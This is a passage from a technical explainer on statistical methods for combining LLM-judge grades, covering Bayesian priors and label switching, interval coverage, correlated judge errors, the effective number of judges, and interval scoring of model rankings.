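The choice of ω changes the ranking by a few places, but other choices of prior can reverse much of it. On GPQA, Vossler and colleagues also tried a diagonal-heavy prior. The diagonal of a confusion matrix contains the probabilities of a correct grade, so this prior encodes the seemingly sensible assumption that judges give the true score most of the time. The resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.558 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.922 for plain averaging. On MMLU Pro, a so-called mixing prior gave −0.886, which is close to a complete reversal.

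Coverage did not reveal the poor ranking on GPQA. With the diagonal-heavy prior it was 0.944, almost exactly the nominal 95%. With 20 candidates and a correlation of −0.558, ranks would typically be wrong by ten places, compared with eight for a random order. Intervals must span much of the list to contain nearly all the reference ranks despite such errors.

Mixture models have two well-known weaknesses that can cause such results. The first is label switching. The likelihood doesn't contain any information about which group of answers is the good one. With two levels, we can replace every accuracy a by 1 − a and exchange r and w for every judge:

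(1 − a) × w + a × r = a × r + (1 − a) × w.

The mirrored account predicts the same grades as the original, including how often the judges agree. In the worked example, it gives A an accuracy of 0.30 and D 0.60, and has judge 1 pass 30% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. The true order becomes D, C, B, A. More levels allow more ways to assign the labels, 6 for three levels and 120 for five. In the geometric picture, each assignment names the corners of the same triangle differently.

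A diagonal-heavy prior makes the mirrored account less plausible but does not exclude it. One such prior expects a judge to pass 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, with densities proportional to r³ and (1 − w)³. Under this prior, the correct account is about 9,000 times as plausible as the mirrored one for judge 1, but only 3.3 times as plausible for a weak judge that passes 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. If that weak judge is the only one, the reversed ranking keeps about 23% of the posterior probability, however many questions are used.

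The sampling method can also return a reversed ranking even if the correct account is far more plausible. It moves through the posterior in small steps, and to get from one account to its mirror image it usually has to pass through accounts in which the judges cannot tell right from wrong. Those accounts fit the grades badly, so a chain of draws that starts near the mirrored account may never leave it, and the resulting intervals are then deceptively narrow.

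If the draws include both accounts, coverage can be perfect even when the order is completely reversed. Suppose 45% of the draws rank 20 candidates correctly and 55% rank them in reverse. The best candidate is first in 45% of the draws and last in the rest, so its average rank is 11.45. The worst candidate's average rank is 9.55. Ranking by these averages therefore reverses the whole list and gives a correlation of −1 with the true order. Yet every interval contains the true rank, because 45% of the draws are correct.

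The second weakness is collapse, in which the model leaves one of the true scores almost unused or gives two of them nearly the same row in the confusion matrix. The judge's triangle then flattens into a line or a point. At the extreme, the model gives every candidate the same true scores and attributes all the differences in their grades to how the judges treat the candidates. Small chance variations then determine the ranking, and the intervals cover most of the list. The GPQA result looks like collapse or a blend of opposite orders, while the near reversal on MMLU Pro looks more like label switching.

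The study's prior rules out the mirrored account for right-or-wrong grading, because r can never be below w. With this prior, the model's ranking on GPQA had a correlation of 0.920 with the reference ranking. That result supports Bayesian models with this kind of prior, not Bayesian methods in general, since the diagonal-heavy prior is also Bayesian and did far worse than a plain average. Without a reference ranking, users of such a model can at least compare its order with the plain mean, run several chains from different starting points, and check whether the fitted judges give better grades to better answers. If the model's order has a strong negative correlation with the mean, it is far more likely that the labels were switched than that the model found the candidates' true order.

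### Credible and confidence intervals

The intervals from a posterior are credible intervals. A 95% credible interval contains the true rank with a probability of at least 95%, given the prior, the likelihood and the grades. A 95% confidence interval is defined by repetition instead. If we repeated the evaluation many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rank, whatever it is, provided the method's assumptions hold.

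Credible intervals have a weaker guarantee over repeated benchmarks. If each benchmark's candidates and judges are drawn at random from the prior, and its grades from the statistical model, 95% credible intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, averaged over all benchmarks. On benchmarks with one particular kind of judge, coverage can be anything from 0 to 100%.

Suppose the prior gives a probability of 98% to the account in which C is first and 2% to the one in which C is third, and that the grades are equally likely under both. C's 95% interval then contains only rank 1. This is correct whenever the first account is true, so coverage averaged over the prior is 98%. But if the panel includes judge 2 as described in the worked example, the second account is true, and repeating the evaluation with new questions gives the same wrong interval every time.

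In well-identified problems, the distinction matters less as data accumulate, because the likelihood outweighs the prior and the two kinds of interval nearly coincide. Here the prior continues to influence anything the grades cannot determine. Real judges are not drawn from anyone's prior, so only tests against reference rankings can show whether a model's 95% intervals have 95% coverage in practice.

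Two further details complicate such tests. Ranks are whole numbers, so an interval often has to include more than 95% of the draws. If a candidate is first in 60% of the draws and second in 40%, its 95% interval has to include both ranks, and therefore all the draws. Errors are also correlated, since one wrong assumption about a judge can shift many candidates at once. A model with a good prior may therefore cover all the candidates on one benchmark and only half of them on another.

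### Regression models for graders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses Bayesian methods differently. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, do not estimate a confusion matrix. They explain each grade by adding up separate effects:

φ = overall level + grader effect + candidate effect.

Cut-points c₁, c₂ and so on divide this continuous scale into grades, such as 1 to 10. The probability of receiving grade s or lower is

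P(grade ≤ s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cₛ − φ))).

If an answer has a 50% chance of getting a 5 or lower from one grader, it has a 73% chance with a second grader whose effect is lower by 1. The model estimates the cut-points from the data, so unlike plain averaging, it doesn't treat the step from 3 to 4 as necessarily equal to the step from 9 to 10.

The grader effect represents general strictness, which does not change the order of the candidates, but measuring it helps explain why graders' scores differ. In simulated data from Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between graders, was below zero, which suggests serious disagreement. Agreement was much higher after they removed the graders' average strictness, because the graders mostly agreed about which answers were better and differed in how generous they were.

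For larger panels, Dubois and colleagues divide graders into humans and language models. Each grader's strictness comes from a distribution for its group, with an unknown mean and spread. If a grader has marked only a few answers, the statistical model pulls its estimated strictness towards the group's average (partial pooling). The difference between the two group means shows whether language models are stricter than humans overall.

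The regression can account for favouritism by adding an effect for each pair of grader and candidate. This corresponds to dropping constancy, and it brings back the same difficulty. In one simulated case, a human and two language models grade two candidates. The regression then has ten free parameters to describe the average grades of only six grader-candidate pairs. Raising a candidate's quality and lowering every grader's favouritism towards it by the same amount leaves the predicted grades unchanged, so only the prior distinguishes quality from favouritism.

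Dubois and colleagues therefore look for self-bias by comparing particular combinations of grader and candidate. One grader gave higher scores to the candidate from its own family than to the other candidate, though the credible intervals partly overlapped. That gap alone does not prove favouritism, because the first candidate may be better. If the gap is larger in the language model's grades than in the human grades, the excess is a sign of bias. This comparison works only if we treat the human grades as the truth.

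All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show which questions the regression can address but not how accurately it ranks real models. *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, recommends Bayesian methods because evaluation data are often noisy or limited. This is mainly sampling uncertainty, whereas Vossler and colleagues need a prior in the simplex study mainly for uncertainty that more data cannot remove.

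### A prior against wordiness

A third design adds a specific bias to the Bradley-Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Right Comparison*, wanted to find the best five of 30 answers using a judge that might prefer elaborate writing. If answer i comes first and answer j second, their model is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ + b(xᵢ − xⱼ) + κ))).

Here xᵢ indicates whether answer i is elaborate, b is the bonus for elaborate writing, and κ is the bonus for appearing first. Normal priors centred on zero keep the strengths and both bonuses small unless the verdicts support larger values. The posterior gives each answer's probability of being in the top five, which the method uses to choose the next pair to compare.

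The first version of the paper said that enough comparisons of the right kinds would identify b. The revised version, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, says they would not, because the verdicts identify only an answer's apparent quality, uᵢ = sᵢ + bxᵢ. The split between true quality, sᵢ, and bonus, bxᵢ, depends on the prior. Randomising the order of the answers does identify κ, because the same answer can appear in either position.

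We can work out how the prior divides it. If the priors have variances 1/λ for the strengths and τ² for the bonus, and the verdicts are numerous enough to fix each uᵢ, the most probable bonus is

b = Σ xᵢuᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + 1/(λτ²)),

with xᵢ and uᵢ measured from their averages. For a large τ, this is simply the slope of a regression of apparent quality on elaborateness. The model therefore attributes almost any association between the two to bias.

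That assumption is right when elaborate answers are no better than terse ones. Xu, Zeng and colleagues built their main test to satisfy it by adding empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to some answers regardless of quality. For five cheaper judges that clearly favored such clauses, the method raised the average share of the true top five found from 0.61 to 0.85. For most of the stronger judges, the ordinary model already found all five. A simple regression on length, applied after an ordinary fit, also reached 0.85, as expected from the formula above.

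The assumption fails when longer answers really are better. On SummEval, where human graders also gave higher scores to longer summaries, the correction reduced the share from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and elaborateness reached about 0.45.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose using a few trusted labels as a check, and applying the correction only if it agrees with those labels at least as well as the ordinary model does. They tested this on 60 sets of answers, drawing the labels 100 times for each set. With five labelled pairs, the correction wrongly passed the check in 2 of 6,000 trials. With ten or more it never did, though with only 60 sets the true rate of sets with such errors could still be as high as 6%. The correction also often failed the check when it would have helped. It passed in 22% of those trials with five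 labels and in 59% with 40, so the average share of the top five rose only to 0.76, when 0.85 was possible.

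## When judges make the same mistakes: why a larger panel may not narrow the uncertainty

The Bayesian model in the simplex study assumes conditional independence, meaning that among answers with the same true score, one judge's grade gives no information about another's. Under this assumption, if judge 1 wrongly passes an answer, judge 2 is no more likely to pass it than any other wrong answer. The judge-aware Bradley-Terry model, with its discrimination weights, makes a similar assumption.

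LLM judges are likely to violate the assumption that judges make errors independently. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists shared training data, similar architectures, reused prompts and common failure modes as causes. For example, a popular misconception in the training data can mislead many models at once.

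*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a cheaper kind of grader, a "decision model", was confidently wrong. LLM judges gave the same wrong grade in 242 of 252 verdicts on these cases (96%). Their general tendency to give that grade would produce a match in only about 50% of verdicts.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose that each of k judges makes an error with variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

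(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The first term in the square brackets comes from the judges' separate variances and the second from their covariances. The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. With r = 0, the k judges count as k independent judges, and with r = 1 they count as one. For nine judges and r = 0.391, m is 9/4.128 = 2.18. As k grows, m approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here, so even an unlimited panel with this correlation would count as fewer than three independent judges.

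### Nine judges, then 32

The value 0.391 comes from Kohli, who tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MNLI dataset, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items each from MNLI and two similar datasets, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

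| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which Kohli drew the nine votes independently, using each judge's confusion matrix measured at three levels of item difficulty. On MNLI, the real panel fell 22 points short of the simulated one. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

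Some of this shortfall may be impossible to close, because when people disagree about an item, the "correct" label is only the most popular one, and a judge that picks another is not clearly mistaken. But when Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, difficulty explained only 7% of the MNLI shortfall using three difficulty levels and 13.5% using ten.

Using different prompts or judges from different vendors did little to make the judges' errors more independent. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of judges at about 2.2, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Judges from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

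*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three datasets with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The effective number was still between 1.97 and 2.23, but it depends on what counts as an error. When the task was to reproduce how the 100 human labels were split, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn people. The researchers projected that an unlimited panel would raise these figures by only 4% to 6%.

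Changing which judges were on the panel helped more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with less accurate ones whose errors were more distinctive. This raised a measure of the variety of the panel's errors by 25% to 56%, and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose the replacements using the correct labels and tested them on the same items, so gains on new items would probably be smaller.

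### What carries over to rankings

Both studies tested votes on single items, not rankings of models. A ranking averages over many questions, which removes some shared errors. For example, if all the judges wrongly pass model A's answer to one question and model B's answer to another, the two errors cancel when the models are compared.

The low value of extra judges does carry over. With r = 0.391, nine judges reduce the variance from judge noise by a factor of 2.18. A single judge achieves the same reduction with 2.18 times as many questions. This takes less than a quarter of the grades the panel needs and also reduces sampling uncertainty, but every candidate has to answer the extra questions.

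The correlation on single items does not show whether the judges favour the same candidates, which depends partly on who is on the panel. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested tended to favour answers from their own family, so the mix of families on a panel can change which of two candidates wins.

### How correlation lowers coverage

Suppose judge noise is the only source of error and a method treats nine correlated judges as independent. The method divides one judge's standard error by √9 = 3 when it should divide by √2.18 = 1.48, so the standard error it reports is about half what it should be. Its nominal 95% interval then extends only 0.96 true standard errors in each direction and covers the true value about 67% of the time.

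The next table repeats the calculation for other panel sizes, with r = 0.391 throughout and standard errors relative to that of one judge.

| Judges | Effective number | Reported standard error | True standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.68 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 86% |
| 9 | 2.18 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 67% |
| 32 | 2.44 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 41% |
| 100 | 2.52 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 24% |

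Going from nine judges to 100 barely reduces the true error, but the reported error falls by 70%.

Estimating the noise from the spread of the nine judges' own grades does not help. When judges' errors are correlated, their grades are closer to one another than to the truth, so the spread is too small and coverage falls to about 60%.

In practice, intervals usually also account for sampling uncertainty, which reduces the effect. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions avoids the problem for errors that vary from answer to answer.

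### Bias shared by every judge

A consistent bias towards one candidate is a separate problem. Like judge 2's leniency towards C, it does not shrink with more questions, and the bootstrap does not reveal it. If every judge favours C equally, the bias does not change the spread between judges or raise r among C's answers, because a correlation measures only variation around the average.

Suppose a 95% interval accounts correctly for all random errors, but the judges' shared bias equals one standard error. Coverage is then 83% instead of 95%. With four times as many questions, the standard error halves while the bias stays the same, so coverage drops to 48%. With 16 times as many, it drops to 2%. We cannot detect this loss of coverage from the grades alone, whichever method we use to build the interval.

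*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a bias shared by LLM judges. It compared five judges with three human raters per item on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. For ratings of how acceptable the language was, the average correlation was 0.356 between two judges and 0.357 between two humans, but only 0.207 between a judge and a human. The judges agreed partly about something that the humans did not value.

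A standard correction for noise estimates what averaging could achieve. If the judges are interchangeable, and the raters too, the correlation between the averages of two unlimited panels is

0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.58.

Adding more judges would bring the average closer to the judges' shared view, but not to the human view. The same calculation gives 0.83 for whether an answer met the verifiable requirements of its task, so the problem is smaller where graders can check an answer objectively.

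### Repairs that use only the grades

The classic method for combining unreliable graders is Dawid-Skene, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each judge's confusion matrix. It then uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The method gives better judges more weight, but it assumes that, given the true label, the judges' errors are independent of one another.

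Kohli found that Dawid-Skene did worse than the majority vote on MNLI, at 70.7% against 72.0%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the shortfall against independent voting. Weighting judges by their accuracy never gained more than 0.2 points, even though the weights were calculated from the correct labels. Weighting them by the correlations between judges closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench, which tests preferences between two answers, but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the shortfall.

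Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence directly, using the Ising model from the physics of magnets. If vⱼ is judge j's vote, 0 or 1, then for each true label

P(votes) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ).

Here hⱼ describes judge j's tendency to vote 1. A positive coupling Wⱼₖ means that judges j and k vote 1 together more often than their separate tendencies imply. If the couplings are the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights adjusted for redundancy among the judges. If the couplings differ, the best rule also depends on which judges agree.

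In a constructed example, judges 1 and 3 usually agree, while judge 2 tends to differ from both. Judge 1 votes 0 and the others vote 1. A method that assumes the judges are independent gives label 1 a probability of 96.8%, but the correct probability is 3.8%. Both calculations use the right error rates for every judge, so the whole difference comes from assuming independence.

The main test used ten judges on three tasks, without labels for fitting the models. The table gives the accuracy of each rule.

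| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better Ising model scored 7 to 10 points higher than the weighted vote. But the comparison does not include the best single judge, which beat every aggregator on three of four datasets in Kohli's study.

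Some of the gain may also be irrelevant to rankings. About half of the summaries were accurate, yet the majority vote was right only 56% of the time, which suggests that most judges strongly favoured one verdict. An aggregator can correct this bias by moving the cut-off between the two verdicts. This changes many individual verdicts, but it does not change the order of the candidates if the bias is equal for all of them.

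*CARE*, by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), looks for hidden factors that influence many judges, such as quality, length or style. It splits the inverse covariance matrix of the judges' scores into one part for direct links between particular judges and another for a few shared factors. The version for graded scores treats the strongest shared factor as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor.

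Zhao and colleagues tested *CARE* on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges. On the six datasets with graded scores, it had a lower average error than every alternative, and its error was 5% to 33% lower than that of plain averaging. On the six datasets with two-way verdicts, one of *CARE*'s two versions was the most accurate method on five. But the version for graded scores was less accurate than plain averaging on three of the six, with 54.3% accuracy against 63.4% in the worst case.

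The weak point of *CARE* is its assumption that the strongest factor shared by the judges is quality. If all the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, its quality estimates will reflect length instead. The Indian-language results suggest that this is a real risk on subjective criteria.

Robust averages have a similar limit. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the mean with the geometric median, which limits the damage when a judge fails outright, for example when unreadable output counts as a score of zero. The geometric median protects a panel only while fewer than half of the judges fail, so it cannot correct a bias that they all share.

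Kohli concludes that the judges, rather than the aggregation rule, set the limit, and extends this to *CARE* without testing it. This is too strong for single verdicts, because the effective number describes an equally weighted average, and the Ising results show that other rules can extract more from the same votes. The conclusion does hold for a bias shared by every judge, because one cannot tell from the votes which common pattern reflects quality.

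### Repairs that use labels

A few trusted labels can supply the missing information, but only if they are free of the judges' biases. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people or models that produced the labels share those biases, the correction fails with no visible sign. The paper proposes a way to measure this shared bias, but every real panel it examined failed the preliminary test of the method's assumptions.

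Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, used labels to correct the panel's confidence. The study used four benchmarks of paired answers with known winners, each with 38 to 174 judges. Li calibrated on half of the pairs and tested on the other half, across 100 random splits. The main measure was log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the method gave the correct answer. Always answering "50%" gives a log loss of 0.693.

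Before calibration, a large panel can be very overconfident. On JudgeBench, with 38 judges, Dawid-Skene picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, but its log loss was 1.68, far worse than always predicting 50%. A simpler Bayesian method, which also assumes that judges err independently, had a log loss of 1.22 with all 38 judges, 0.80 with the ten most accurate and 0.50 with the best three. The larger panels included weaker judges, but lower accuracy alone cannot make a forecast worse than 50-50. The method counted correlated votes as separate evidence, so it gave wrong answers probabilities near 100%.

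Calibration fits a curve that converts these raw probabilities into ones that match the labelled results. After calibration, keeping all the judges worked better than keeping only the best five. On RewardBench 2, the log loss was 0.006 with all the judges and 0.013 with the best five. Dawid-Skene's log loss on that benchmark fell from 1.88 to 0.005. About 30 labels gave most of the improvement. Li therefore advises against discarding weak judges when labels are available.

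However, the calibrated figures are hard to reconcile with the panel's accuracy. Every wrong pick adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so the calibrated log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench implies that at most 2.3% of picks were wrong. Before calibration, the same method was wrong on 26% of pairs, and calibration only adjusts one number per pair. This could happen if the data usually list the correct answer in the same position, because a calibration curve could fit that pattern without any information from the judges. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures are weak evidence for keeping every judge.

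Even a sound calibration of this kind would not be enough for a ranking, because a single curve for all verdicts can correct general overconfidence but not leniency toward C alone. Correcting that leniency requires labelled answers from each candidate.

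## What rank correlation and coverage can and cannot establish

In the simplex study, the Bayesian model's intervals contain the reference rank more often than the bootstrap's do. How much this result establishes depends on the number of candidates, the width of the intervals, the source of the reference ranking and the choice of judges.

### Few candidates, coarse measures

On the conversation benchmark MTBench, the study ranks only six models. If one pair of neighbours swaps places, Σd² is 2 and

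ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35) = 0.943.

No value lies between this one and 1.000, so two methods with these correlations differ by a single swap. Coverage is also coarse, because it changes in steps of one sixth. If misses are independent, a method that misses one rank in five on average still covers all six models about 26% of the time.

The science benchmark GPQA has 18 candidates, so coverage in a single ranking moves in steps of 0.056. Suppose a method's 95% intervals really do have 95% coverage, and misses are independent. Its measured coverage then has a standard deviation of

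√(0.95 × 0.05 / 18) = 0.051,

and it will cover 16 or fewer of the 18 candidates in about 23% of tests. A measured coverage of 0.889 is therefore weak evidence against it.

However, misses are not independent, because a candidate wrongly ranked first pushes others down. In the worked example with 10,000 questions, judge 2's leniency towards C causes three misses among four candidates. If misses always came in threes, 18 candidates would give only as much information as six independent ones, and the standard deviation would be about 0.09.

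Rank correlation is noisy too. In a comparison of priors, Vossler and colleagues report a correlation of 0.920 for their Bayesian model on GPQA, with an interval from 0.869 to 0.946. That interval comes from resampling and treats the 18 ranked models as fixed. If we treat them as a sample from a larger pool, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.79 to 0.97. Comparing two aggregators on the same models removes some of this noise, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily disappear with a different set of models.

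A coarse ranking can also produce a high correlation. Suppose an aggregator correctly sorts 18 models into a top six, a middle six and a bottom six, but orders each group at random. Its average correlation with the true ranking is still 0.89. The GPQA candidates range from Mistral 7B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the ranking is easy. A buyer choosing among the best six models needs the correlation within that group, which averages zero in this example.

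### Which differences exceed the noise

The bootstrap and the Bayesian model differ most clearly in coverage on MMLU Pro, a set of exam questions with 19 candidates. The bootstrap covers 9 of 19 (0.474), with a printed interval of 0.49 to 0.68. In the comparison of priors, the Bayesian model covers 17 of 19 (0.895), with an interval of 0.895 to 1.000. These intervals are far apart, but the two methods' intervals overlap on GPQA and SummEval, so the evidence there that one covers better is much weaker. Overlap does not prove that the methods are equal, and an interval for the difference between them on the same resamples would be a sharper test.

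The bootstrap's 0.474 lies outside its interval, as do other figures in the study. Prediction-powered inference, which uses a few trusted labels to correct the judges' average error, has a coverage of 1.000 on MMLU Pro with 10% of the questions labelled, but the interval for that coverage ends at 0.947. One of the rejected priors has a correlation of 0.921 on GPQA, above its interval's upper limit of 0.896.

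Such results need not be misprints, because each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, and this can shift a jumpy quantity like coverage in one direction. The intervals in the comparison of priors come from only 50 resamples, so each end depends on the one or two most extreme resamples, and the intervals are at best a rough guide to the noise. Vossler and colleagues also ran the same prior in a separate comparison with other aggregators, and its coverages on GPQA and MMLU Pro were different there, which is another reason not to read much into small gaps.

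The coverage gap depends heavily on how the test divides the questions. An earlier version of the study analysed each benchmark in parts, such as high school physics and college physics, and averaged the results. In that version, the bootstrap's coverage on MMLU Pro was 0.898, and the Bayesian model's was 0.931 or 0.938, depending on ω, the parameter for uneven treatment of candidates. The gap was about 4 percentage points, compared with 42 in the later figures.

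Pooling the questions would explain much of this change, although other details may also have changed. The later coverage is exactly 9 in 19, which suggests that it comes from a single ranking of all the candidates. The bootstrap's coverage falls when each ranking uses more questions, as it does in the worked example. This study's coverage rates therefore don't apply to other benchmarks, but coverage on those benchmarks also falls as the number of questions grows.

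### Coverage without width

An interval from 1 to K always contains the reference rank, so coverage alone cannot show that a method is useful. On GPQA, a badly chosen prior gave a coverage of 0.944 even though the resulting ranking was mostly in reverse order.

The interval score, which Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery described in 2007, combines width and coverage in one number. For an interval from l to u with a nominal level of 1 − α, it is

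score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance from the true value to the interval,

where the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better. At the 95% level, α is 0.05, so each place by which an interval misses costs 40 points.

If a candidate's true rank is 7, the interval 3 to 5 has a width of 2 and misses by two places, so it scores 2 + 40 × 2 = 82. The interval 1 to 18 contains the true rank, so it scores only its width, 17. Lower scores are better, so a narrow interval that misses can score much worse than a very wide one that contains the true rank.

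The factor of 40 makes an honest interval the best choice. Lowering the bottom limit by one place adds 1 penalty point but removes 40 whenever the true rank lies below that limit. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of such a miss exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the top, so a method gets its best expected score by leaving about 2.5% of the probability outside each end of the interval. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score.

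The next table applies the score to the four candidates in the worked example. Width means the upper limit minus the lower limit.

| Intervals | Coverage | Average width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, 100 questions | 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bootstrap, 1,000 questions | 75% | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Bootstrap, 10,000 questions | 25% | 0 | 40.0 |
| Bayesian model with uneven treatment allowed, 10,000 questions | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
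| 1 to 4 for every candidate | 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With 1,000 questions, the bootstrap's intervals are already worse than the uninformative interval from 1 to 4. The Bayesian model's intervals and the uninformative interval both have perfect coverage, but their scores differ by a factor of three.

The simplex study shows rank intervals only in plots, so we can only partly apply the score to the real benchmarks. On MMLU Pro, the bootstrap missed 10 of 19 candidates. Each miss adds at least 40 points, so misses alone add at least 21 points to the average score, before we count any width. The interval from 1 to 19, which covers every rank, scores only 18. On GPQA, the bootstrap's coverage was 56%, so misses add at least 17.8 points to the average, compared with a score of 17 for the interval from 1 to 18. On both benchmarks, the bootstrap's 95% intervals therefore scored worse than intervals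 that cover every rank.

The Bayesian model's two misses on MMLU Pro add a penalty of at least 4.2 points. If each miss was by one place, the model beats the uninformative interval as long as its own intervals are, on average, less than about 14 places wide. Vossler and colleagues describe its intervals as wider than the bootstrap's, especially for candidates in the middle of the ranking. We can tell that the model avoids the bootstrap's overconfidence, but without the average widths we can't tell how much it narrows down the ranks.

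Some studies report both interval width and coverage. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated judges that grade 60%, 70% or 80% of answers correctly. Every method that used labels to correct the judge had coverage near 95% or above. With the 60% judge, however, r − w is only 0.2, and the correction that divides by it gave intervals about ten times as wide as the most efficient methods did, a difference that coverage alone would not show.

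*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared successive versions of coding agents and simulated random audits of 80 tasks. Using only the audited labels gave intervals 14.9 percentage points wide on average, with 94.3% coverage. Adding the judges' grades through a tuned form of prediction-powered inference reduced the width to 14.2 points with almost the same coverage. The intervals were about 5% narrower, a modest benefit that can't be seen from coverage alone. The untuned form increased the width to 19.8 points. Intervals from the judges' grades alone contained the reference difference in only 80% of cases.

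The interval score is an average, so it can hide a few bad cases. A method with 98% coverage under nine kinds of judge error and 50% under a tenth averages 93%, which looks nearly ideal. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) therefore reports the worst coverage in any scenario alongside the interval score.

### Errors in the reference ranking

The reference ranking for GPQA and MMLU Pro comes from answer keys, which do not depend on the judges. For Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, it comes from the same two judges being tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They graded each answer first without a reference solution and then with one, and the second set of grades was treated as the truth.

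Giving the judges reference solutions should prevent many mistakes, but any error that remains can affect both the reference ranking and the ranking being tested. Suppose the judges in the worked example grade again with reference solutions and make no mistakes, except that judge 2 still passes 60% of C's wrong answers. The average pass rates are then 0.72 for C, 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.40 for D, so the reference order is C, A, B, D, the same wrong order that plain averaging gave. Averaging would score a correlation of 1 instead of 0.4, and the bootstrap's coverage with 10,000 questions would be 100% instead of 25%.

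How often real judges repeat their errors in this way is an open question, but giving them a scoring standard does not make them reliable. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gave judges and human graders the same standard for marking students' solutions, and the judges deviated from the accepted marks far more than the humans did. The most common fault, in 26 of the cases it classified (40.6%), was misjudging the severity of errors. Judges also often gave partial credit for missing reasoning. The rate may differ for answers by language models, but a judge that credits missing reasoning would probably do so in both rounds on Omni-MATH.

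The benchmark's own grader is not an independent check. *Omni-MATH* (2024) introduced a smaller grading model, Omni-Judge, and validated it by measuring its agreement with GPT-4o. The two ranked the tested models identically, but two language models can agree because they make the same errors.

The correctness of the final answer is a better reference for many of these problems. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) kept only the Omni-MATH problems that a program can score, dropping those that depend on a figure or whose answer describes a family of solutions. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) used a cleaned version of the benchmark with 4,181 problems that have usable final answers. Repeating the simplex study's test on such problems would show how much its Omni-MATH results depend on the judges' second round. But a final answer is only right or wrong, so this reference cannot test grades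 for partial credit.

Human ratings avoid the judges' shared errors but add errors of their own. Suppose models A and B have true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.65, and their successes are independent. Scoring them on 100 questions with an exact answer key puts B ahead in about 22% of samples. With a rater who misjudges one answer in ten, that rises to about 28%. When the human ratings put B ahead, an aggregator that ranks the two models correctly scores lower. Such noise usually lowers correlation and coverage, whereas errors shared by the judges and the reference raise them.

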